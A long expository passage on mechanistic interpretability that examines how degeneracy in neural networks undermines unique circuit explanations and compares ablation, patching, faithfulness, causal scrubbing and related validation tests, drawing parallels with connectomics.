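| Labels | Cell types | Only a position in the architecture |
| Completeness | Counts synapses, but not how strongly they act | Complete and exact |

A language model can be trained on a task indirectly. GPT-2's developers trained it to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to perform the indirect-object task specifically. But ordinary text includes sentences that involve this task, and naming the right person in them lowers the prediction error.

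### Different weights, same function

A network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is enough to show why weights are hard to compare. It receives two numbers, *p* and *q*. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

unit 1 = max(0, *p* + *q*)

unit 2 = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

output = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

If *p* and *q* can only be 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is exclusive or (XOR). Unit 1 is active when at least one input is 1, and unit 2 is active only when both are.

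We can now swap the two hidden units, together with all their weights. The unit in second place used to detect "both on" and now detects "at least one on". Every weight is in a different position, but the output is the same for any *p* and *q*.

Rescaling the weights can also leave the output unchanged. If we multiply unit 2's incoming weights and bias by 10, it computes max(0, 10*p* + 10*q* − 10), so its activation is ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from −2 to −0.2, cancels this for every input. Any positive number would work in place of 10, so infinitely many sets of weights compute this function.

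Large networks can be rearranged in the same way. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can go in any of 479,001,600 orders without changing the network's predictions, as long as the output weights move with them.

The arbitrary numbering of heads matters little for a claim about one network, since one can specify which head is meant. It becomes a problem when someone applies the claim to another network, where the head with the same number may do something unrelated. Rescaling also makes the size of a weight an unreliable sign of its importance. In the original example, all four weights into the hidden units are 1, and after rescaling two of them are 10, although the computation is unchanged. Synapse counts can't be rescaled in this way, because synapses, such as the 103 from the JO-CE neurons to aBN1 in the fly, are physical objects.

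### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Swapping and rescaling leave the mechanism alone. Another two-unit network computes XOR in a different way:

unit 1 = max(0, *p* − *q*)

unit 2 = max(0, *q* − *p*)

output = unit 1 + unit 2

This one takes differences between the inputs, whereas the earlier network in effect counts how many are on.

| *p*, *q* | Counting network: units 1 and 2 | Output | Difference network: units 1 and 2 | Output |
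|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks are a small example of degeneracy. Their outputs are identical on these four inputs, but no swapping or rescaling turns one network into the other. Their outputs can differ on inputs outside the task. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0.

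In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back in at each step. Each was trained on one of four tasks: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, or tracking a position from speed and direction. In the basic set-up, the researchers trained 50 networks of 128 units on each task, starting each network from different random weights and continuing until the error had almost stopped falling.

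They then compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (in the comparison task, only the delay) and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they approximated each network's activity by a linear rule that carries it from one time step to the next, and measured how much these rules still differed after being rotated to match as closely as possible. For weights, they paired the units of two networks to make the weights as similar as possible, so that swapped units wouldn't count as a difference, and measured the remaining distance.

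| Change | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Training that reshapes the network's internal features more | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The first row counts against using weights as anatomy. When the comparison task also required the networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses, their dynamics became more alike while their weights grew further apart. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase in weight distance partly to harder tasks pushing the weights further from their random starting values. Some of the distance may also be meaningless, because with the activation function they used, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit doesn't change the network's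 function, but their distance formula still counts it as a difference.

The row for larger networks is more encouraging, but Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant as they widened the networks. Under standard training, wider networks tend to change their internal features less, which can make their dynamics more varied. The study therefore doesn't show whether two language models of the same size, trained from different seeds, would be more alike than two small recurrent networks.

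A distance between networks also doesn't measure whether a person would explain them differently. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, looked at the explanations themselves. They trained 20 networks of 100 neurons, each from a different seed, to switch between four rhythms in response to a pulse. The rhythms ranged from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles a second. Training scored only which frequencies dominated the output and did not specify the internal mechanism.

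The networks switched rhythm by bringing in a different set of neurons, shifting the average activity of the whole network, or changing the neurons' timing so that some frequencies cancelled out in the combined output. The method used for a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run, but in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm used a largely separate population of neurons. Someone who studied only one network would have found both the separate population and a particular way of switching, but could not have known which would recur in other runs.

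### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

Neuroscientists had already met this problem in simulations of the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. This cluster of stomach neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model with one neuron for each group and seven synapses between them. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, enough to overpower the receiving neuron. They also chose five or six versions of each neuron with different electrical properties, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

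Of these, 4,047,375, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept a model only if all 15 of its features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 models, or 2.2% of the total. These still included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength.

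Tightening the standard further narrowed the range of synapse strengths surprisingly little. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the surviving models, with a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 models, and most synapse strengths in these groups still covered the whole range. The percentages depend on the values in the researchers' grid, so they don't estimate how many real lobsters have unusual synapses. But earlier experiments had measured severalfold differences between animals in the electrical properties of the same identified neuron, which is consistent with the wide variation among the models.

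Unlike the other six, the seventh synapse, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was weak in almost all the surviving models. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, and experiments show that it is weak in real animals too. A claim about this synapse would have been safe even for someone who had studied just one model, but a claim about any of the other six could have been an accident of that model, and they would have needed the full collection to tell the difference. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) uses 100 models with different parameters and similar output, so that its conclusion does not depend on one initial set of parameters.

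### Many explanations of a single network

Degeneracy may be a problem even when explaining a single network whose weights are fixed and fully known. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network has only one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. They approached it in two ways that correspond to the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability.

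In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that performs the task and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates.

A unit can have more than one reading. Unit 1 of the counting network above takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. With a dividing line between 0 and 1, it computes "at least one on". With the line between 1 and 2, it computes "both on". The second reading fails in this network because both units would then read 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), which need different outputs. Far more readings survive this kind of check in the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, which has an extra layer. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

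The algorithm-first strategy starts from a hypothetical algorithm and searches for activations that correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a candidate match, the researcher patches the matching activations, makes the same substitution in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues studied a network deep enough to implement 56 formulas for XOR, counting only those built from "and", "or" and "not". They tried two of these formulas. Both passed perfectly, and together they had 159 matches in different parts of the network.

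As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between algorithm and activations.

These totals overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count as two explanations. XOR is also a simple task, with four distinct inputs apart from random noise. The finding that two different algorithms both passed the intervention test is harder to dismiss, because those explanations differ on what the network computes in its intermediate steps.

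Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are drastically simpler than a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They took one step toward larger networks by testing one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

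They also tried preferring the simplest explanation, but this did not single one out. Another response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if it is not unique. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it gives up on establishing which algorithm the network runs. Someone who says that GPT-2 finds all the names and discards the repeated one is making a claim about its algorithm, and a rival description that predicts equally well would cast doubt on that claim.

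Requiring more of the network does reduce the number of possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no clear change after that. Prinz and colleagues suggest something similar about their lobster models. Real pyloric neurons keep working under many different chemical signals, and a model that had to do the same would have fewer acceptable settings. Together with Huang and colleagues' results on harder tasks, this supports Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, that the more a task demands, the fewer ways there are to perform it. The number did not fall to one in any of these studies.

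### What connectomes leave out

Connectomes are less complete than the comparison so far suggests. Litwin-Kumar and Turaga (2019) point out in *Constraining computational models using electron microscopy wiring diagrams* that even a complete connectome leaves many of a model's parameters unknown. The builders of the fly models had to predict, fit or assume some of them. Kyllmann and Keesey add that a connectome shows one brain at one moment, so it misses how synapses rewire over the animal's lifetime and the chemical signals that change how neurons respond.

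A model's behavior can depend on differences too small for anatomists to measure. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) tried to activate the silent populations in the model of the macaque's visual areas by increasing the outside input to excitatory neurons in the two deepest layers. In their mathematical version of the model, multiplying that input by 1.007662217 left the network quiet, while multiplying it by 1.007662218 led to unrealistically intense activity.

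They used activity to correct the wiring. They required that no population fall silent and that the network stay stable, then calculated which connections to adjust. Small changes were enough, and the resulting activity was realistic for each layer and area. Neuroscientists, too, sometimes have to fit anatomy to data, but the adjusted wiring diagram is then no longer independent of activity, so later agreement with the same kind of data is weaker evidence.

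Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out how much other data it takes to fill in what a connectome leaves out. A simulated network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring based on real connectomes, one from the fly larva's movement system and one from the adult fly's system for sensing direction.

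With the connectome, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance. Without it, predictions for the unrecorded neurons failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons do together, and not on the size of the network. A large network whose neurons mostly rise and fall in a few shared patterns therefore needs few recordings. A connectome leaves a good deal open, but it makes an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable with a modest number of recordings. The T4c measurement, which separated three groups of fly models in the previous section, played the same role as these recordings.

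People who study artificial networks face none of these gaps. They can record every activation on any input without error. They can run the same network on the same input repeatedly and get the same result, apart from any randomness they add, whereas an experimenter who stimulates ten flies per cell type is working with animals that differ from one another. They can also ablate a head without damaging its neighbours, then restore it.

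These advantages let researchers determine what the network does in any given situation, but not which short description of it is right. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to their networks and still ended up with thousands of explanations. Kyllmann and Keesey remark, plausibly, that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without a detailed wiring diagram, but the diagram isn't enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip whose wiring they knew completely. The methods revealed some structure in the data but did not produce a useful account of how the chip processes information. Researchers can at least look up the right answer for a chip, because engineers designed it and wrote down what each part is for, but nobody designed the circuits in a trained network.

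### What can stand in for anatomy

A trained network's architecture does resemble anatomy. Engineers fix the arrangement of layers, heads and MLPs before training begins, and it is the same for every seed. This arrangement rules out some claims. Within a single pass through GPT-2 small, a head in layer 3 cannot use a result from a head in layer 5, and information can move from one token to another only through an attention head. But all 12 heads in a layer have the same architecture, so we can't tell from the architecture which of them copies names.

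The remaining constraints have to come from evidence that had no influence on the claim. New kinds of input can provide it. For example, a single input outside the task is enough to tell the two XOR networks apart. Networks trained from other seeds can also provide it. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same across training runs, and cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the heads that carried it out changed. They add that the individual features found by separately trained sparse autoencoders can be unstable too. Researchers can also build a mechanism into a network on purpose, which is called planting a circuit. They then know the mechanism in advance, as Jonas and Kording did for their chip, and can check whether a method finds it.

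Interventions are the most direct source, if the researcher commits to the details beforehand. Both algorithms in the study by Méloux and colleagues passed an intervention test, but only after a search of every place in the network where each might fit. Fixing the place in advance rules out that search. In the counting network, the claim that unit 2 detects "both on" implies that setting unit 2 to zero will raise the output for 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs unchanged. If unit 2 detected "*q* without *p*", as it does in the difference network, the output for 0, 1 would drop from 1 to 0 instead. A researcher who has written down the unit, its role and these numbers before intervening cannot rescue a failed claim by moving it to unit 1.

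## Scoring a fixed claim by intervening on the network

A prediction such as "setting unit 2 to zero raises the output for 1, 1 from 0 to 2" is easy to check in a network with two hidden units. In a language model, researchers must also decide which parts to replace, what to replace them with, and how to turn the outcome into a score. They have developed several such tests that need no trained parts of their own. These tests can refute different kinds of claim, and a claim that passes one may fail another.

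### What to put in place of an activation

The output of the counting network is unit 1 − 2 × unit 2. On the network's four inputs, unit 2 takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Zero ablation sets unit 2 to 0, and mean ablation sets it to 0.25 if the reference inputs are these four. Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on an input picked at random from the four, which is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4.

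| Input | Intact output | Unit 2 set to zero | Unit 2 set to its mean | Unit 2 resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or −2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 or 0 |

Zero ablation makes unit 2 look relevant to one input, while the other two methods make it look relevant to all four. Each column correctly reports the effect of a different intervention. The zero column shows what the network does when the unit is set to zero, and the last column shows what it does when the unit's value is unrelated to the current input.

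Unit 2 never takes the value 0.25 on these inputs. In a large network, replacing an activation with an average or a zero may likewise give the later layers a value they never received during training. Performance may then drop because those layers react badly to the unfamiliar value, not because they lost information they needed. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) recommends resampling for this reason. Researchers usually want to test the claim that a part's activation carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling keeps the activation normal for that part and removes only its connection to the current input.

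However, resampling solves the problem only for one part at a time. If unit 1 takes its value from the input (1, 1) and unit 2 takes its value from (0, 0), the two units hold 2 and 0, a pair that no input to the network produces.

Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference inputs, which can be useful. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template. An ablated head could therefore still pass on that a name belongs at a certain place, but not which name it was or whether it had occurred before. If they had averaged over ordinary indirect-object sentences, the ablated heads would still have passed on that one name occurs twice, because every such sentence repeats a name.

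### Patching a single route

Replacing a head's output affects every later part that uses it. Path patching limits the change to one chosen component. The researcher runs the network on the original sentence and on an altered one, and records every head's output. In a third run, on the original sentence, the researcher replaces the output of the head under study with its output from the altered sentence and keeps all other heads at their original outputs. The change can then reach the chosen component only directly or through MLPs. Finally, the researcher gives that component the input it received in the third run and lets everything after it respond normally.

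The same operation can test a claim about the route information takes through the network. According to the indirect-object claim, the duplicate token and induction heads supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences with altered position information. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. These results are consistent with the claim, and they could have contradicted it. If the heads had passed on the name's identity rather than its position, changing the name would have had the larger effect.

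An attention head that has a small effect along one route may still be involved, since it may act through other routes. Testing every complete route from input to output is rarely practical, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Faithfulness

To find out whether a proposed circuit is enough for the behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well what remains reproduces the full network. This is the circuit's faithfulness. A common version puts the score on a scale where 0 is the empty circuit, with every candidate part ablated, and 1 is the full network:

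F = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-network score − empty-circuit score)

For the indirect-object task, the full network's average logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, at 3.10. If the empty circuit scored 0, F would be 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, which matches the 87% that Wang and colleagues report without subtracting a baseline. The baseline matters more for a measure like accuracy. Suppose a circuit picks the right one of two names 80% of the time and the full network does so 99.3% of the time. The ratio of these accuracies is 0.81, but an empty circuit that guesses is right half the time, so F is only (80 − 50) / (99.3 − 50) = 0.61.

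F can be negative or greater than 1. A value of 1.2 means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the network does, which is a mismatch.

A low F counts against the claim that these parts are sufficient. The labels on the parts play no role in calculating F, so a high F is not evidence that the labels are correct. Swapping the names "induction head" and "name mover" throughout the paper would not change the circuit's score.

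An average can also hide large disagreements on particular inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the indirect-object circuit, with F at 0.956, gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the network gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The circuit therefore explains the network's correct answers on this task far better than its errors.

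The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose that the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the two orders on the indirect-object circuit. Calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores. It also produced outliers of tens of thousands of per cent, as we would expect when the network's own logit difference is close to zero.

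### Why the ablation belongs in the claim

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any ablation test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to replace whole parts, single connections or complete paths
- what value to put in
- at which tokens to do it
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

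They looked up these choices in seven published studies and found that no two studies had made all six in the same way.

A researcher can test whether a circuit suffices by running a normal sentence and ablating everything outside the circuit, or by running a corrupted sentence and patching in the circuit's normal activations. These tests are not equivalent, because in the second, information from the normal sentence can leave the circuit and travel through connections that the claim does not mention.

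The score for the indirect-object circuit depended heavily on the ablation choices. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially, and averaging over a larger set of reference sentences also raised it. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Ablating a head at every token gave lower scores than ablating it only at the tokens where the claim gives it no role. Some combinations produced scores below 0% or above 100%. The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim, which specifies particular connections at particular tokens, had a median well over 100%. For the same circuit, Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.956 with averaged replacement values, 0.644 with resampled values and 0.906 with learned values.

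Faithfulness scores may differ between ablation methods because the methods remove different information, not because the scores are arbitrary. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, so the network's mechanism is known. One such network computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries several kinds of information, but the head uses only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling preserves that information and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection appears essential.

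Earlier researchers used this network to compare three automatic circuit-finding methods. They graded the methods against the connections needed under zero ablation, although the methods used resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the connections needed under resampling and had each method ablate single connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

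The choice of ablation partly defines the task. A circuit for the indirect object has to establish that a name comes next and select the right one under zero ablation, but it only has to select the name when the other heads' outputs are replaced by averages over three-name sentences. The claim "These 26 heads perform indirect object identification" is therefore too vague to test. A testable version would state that the heads retain, say, 85% of the average logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by its average over a given number of three-name sentences from the same template. Someone who wants to make a broader claim can name several ablations in advance and require the circuit to pass under all of them, provided that each one fits the claimed task.

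### Completeness, minimality and compensation

Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer and needs only one of them. A circuit that contains one route will be perfectly faithful, yet it leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch such omissions. Write D for the average logit difference, M for the full network, C for the circuit and K for any set of parts in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

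|D(C without K) − D(M without K)|

is small for every choice of K. In other words, the circuit and the network should respond in the same way to the same damage. In the two-route example, let K be the whole of the listed route. The circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the network succeeds by its other route, and the gap between them exposes the omission.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could not try them all. They tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, and reached gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the team's own definition. The subsets found by this search mixed heads from several classes, and the team did not explain them.

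They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the network's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was better by faithfulness alone. But tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, and the full circuit had passed these easier tests.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each part *v* there must be some set K for which

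|D(C without K and *v*) − D(C without K)|

is large. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a lenient test. One per cent is a small effect, and the definition lets the researcher pick a different K for each head. Wang and colleagues usually removed the other heads in the same class, and chose more carefully where that was not enough. In a frozen test they would have to name those sets beforehand, along with the size of effect that counts. (*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns minimality and related criteria into formal statistical tests.)

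These definitions allow for other removals because a network can compensate for damage, as GPT-2 small did with its backup name movers. In the intact network, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured the giver's name. The team suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. They did not test this, and left open whether the same thing happens on other tasks.

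Compensation makes a small drop after ablation ambiguous. Path patching straight to the output helps because it holds all the other heads at their original values, so they can't compensate. Including the backup heads in a circuit also makes the claim partly about an ablated network.

### Swapping a step in the algorithm and the network

Testing a claim that a network implements an algorithm requires predictions from that algorithm. Researchers can get them with interchange interventions, which Méloux and colleagues used in their algorithm-first search. The researcher runs the algorithm and the network on one input, replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching value in the network with those computed from another input, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

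Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*, and the claim is that a certain location in the network holds *x* + *y*. On the input 1, 2, 3, the algorithm and the network both output 6. The researcher then replaces the intermediate value in each with its value from the input 4, 5, 6. The algorithm's stored sum changes from 3 to 9, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the location holds *x* + *y*, the network will also output 12. If it holds only *x*, the network will output 9, and if it holds the complete sum, 15. If the later layers ignore the location, the output will stay at 6, even if a probe could read *x* + *y* from it perfectly.

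Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It needs a baseline because some swaps don't change the algorithm's output. If the later layers don't use the location and the digits are random, the adding network will still match the algorithm 6.7% of the time, when the two inputs have the same *x* + *y*.

The baseline can be much higher for tasks with few possible answers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With three equally common shapes, transferring the first pair's result from another input changes that result only 4 times in 9. A location with no effect would therefore score 56% if the network does the task correctly. A researcher can avoid this by using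 only transfers that change the algorithm's answer.

The test can distinguish between networks trained on the same task. Geiger and colleagues tested whether two networks trained on logically complex inference problems followed an algorithm based on the structure of the sentences. A network built on BERT answered 88% of the problems correctly and partly followed the algorithm, while a recurrent network answered 46% correctly and showed no sign of following it.

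The method's main weakness is the choice of location. Geiger and colleagues searched many candidate locations, and in the study by Méloux and colleagues, two different algorithms passed perfectly after such a search. Conversely, testing the wrong locations may miss a structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. Learned alignments, as in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), make the search more powerful but add trained parts to the test.

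Patching can also put the network in a state that no single input would produce, because the patched activations come from one real input and the surrounding activations come from another.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test usually changes one or a few intermediate values. Causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, makes all the replacements that the claim permits, in a single run. The researcher first writes the claim as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Activations that are irrelevant under the claim can then be replaced with their values on random inputs, and relevant ones with their values on random inputs that give the corresponding step the same value. The procedure works back from the output to the inputs, drawing new examples for each part. If the claim is right, performance should hardly change.

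The counting network shows how strict this test is. Suppose we claim that unit 1 computes "at least one on" and unit 2 computes "both on". For the input 1, 0, the claim implies that we can replace unit 1's value with its value on 0, 1 or 1, 1 without changing the output. But unit 1 is 2 on the input 1, 1, and using that value changes the output from 1 to 2. Over all four inputs, the scrubbed network gives exactly the right output only two times in three. If we change the label for unit 1 to "how many are on", the output is right every time, whereas faithfulness could not have distinguished the two labels.

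The result also depends on the metric. If we count any output above 0.5 as "on" and anything else as "off", the wrong label scores 100% too, because its errors never cross that threshold.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team claimed that two heads jointly check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further claims described how these heads get their information. The team scored each combination on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. The main claim scored 88% with one addition, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. Adding claims permitted more replacements and lowered the score.

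They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. According to this account, the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The account recovered only 35% of the network's performance. They then revised the account to let the head compare runs of three tokens and use more information from the first layer, and the score rose to 86%. They made these changes while watching the score, so the 86% measures only how well the revised account fits.

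Nobody knows exactly how to interpret a score like 72%. Some months later, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that he regretted having thought he understood these numbers. A claim that scores 50% might be mostly right with some details missing, or wrong in a way that matters. He also called the method's results for the indirect-object circuit mediocre, and the low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test.

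A high score can also mislead, and Redwood Research describes several ways this can happen. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a part detects. A claim may omit parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, and so overstate how much of the network's performance the remaining parts explain. Sampling two correlated activations independently can remove noise that was hurting the network, which makes the claim look better than it is. The test is also limited to replacements that exist in the data, so it cannot make a swap if no other sentence has the property that matters under the claim.

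### Comparing the intermediate steps themselves

Both interchange interventions and causal scrubbing judge a claim by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that this leaves the intermediate steps without a direct check. They treat an interpretation as a readable program whose steps correspond to successive components of the network. Two kinds of translation connect them: one converts activations into the program's values, and the other converts those values back into activations. They then set out four axioms, each of which has to hold on all but a small fraction of inputs, ε:

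1. If the program and the network both run from the start up to any step, their results match after translation.
2. If a single step of the program starts from the network's own translated activations, its result matches that of the corresponding component.
3. If the program replaces everything in the network up to any step, the network's final output stays the same.
4. If the program replaces a single component, the final output stays the same.

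The second and fourth axioms test each step separately, while the first and third test the steps in sequence. Both kinds are necessary because errors can accumulate. If ten steps each fail on 5% of inputs, running them in sequence could fail on up to half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses such as "*a* is true or *b* is false", and at least one of the two conditions in each clause must hold. The network has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the five variables satisfies all ten clauses. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

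In their interpretation, the first block parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons check whether various assignments satisfy the formula, and the last step outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active. In the simpler of their two descriptions of the neurons, each neuron is active if the formula is true under any assignment on its list. The other description uses decision trees, which also allow for assignments that make a neuron less active. They fitted both descriptions to one set of formulas and tested them on another. The table gives upper 95% confidence limits for the error rates of individual steps.

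| Step | Intermediate result differs | Final answer changes when the program's step replaces the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Check assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Check assignments, simpler description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Answer "yes" if any neuron is active | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows show why the intermediate results need their own check. The simpler description is worse at predicting what the neurons do, yet substituting it for them changes fewer answers. This is possible because the last step needs only one active neuron, so many mistakes about the others have no effect. Testing only the final answers would have favoured the less accurate description.

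The near-perfect result for reading the clauses depends on ignoring the order of the two conditions in a clause. If order counts, the error rate rises to 84.9%. Palumbo and colleagues argue that order can be ignored because it doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on the second block. To substitute the program for the neurons, they also had to set each active neuron to 2, although they counted a neuron as active at 0.5 or above. Without this boost, the substitution changed 24.9% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler description. The low rates in the last column therefore hold only when the neurons' activity is exaggerated.

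They also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For the middle step, they counted two values as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation, and the explanation matched perfectly. When they rounded the values to one decimal place and compared them directly, ε for that step rose to 1, the worst possible result. A claim about intermediate steps is therefore incomplete until it includes a rule for when two values count as equal.

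## Setting the data, the pass mark and the comparison before the test

Redwood Research's revised account of induction heads scored 86% under causal scrubbing, but the team had revised it while watching the score. The revised account may well be better, but checking that would require a test fixed in advance. The quality of that test would depend on its data, its pass mark and the case used for comparison.

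### What makes data new

The philosopher John Worrall argued that data can support a theory, whatever their date, if nobody used them to build it. This account is known as use-novelty. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity implies, and Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the missing amount in 1915. The theory had no adjustable constant that Einstein could have set to fit the older observations, so they still tested it.

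By this standard, sentences that linguists published years ago can test a claim about GPT-2, as long as they did not shape the claim. They can shape it even if the researcher never runs them, for example when someone reads that a circuit fails on a certain kind of sentence and allows for this in a new claim. A newly generated sentence may still closely resemble the ones that shaped the claim. If it only puts different names into one of the 15 templates in which Wang and colleagues found their circuit, it can reveal that a claim depends on particular names, but not that it depends on the templates.

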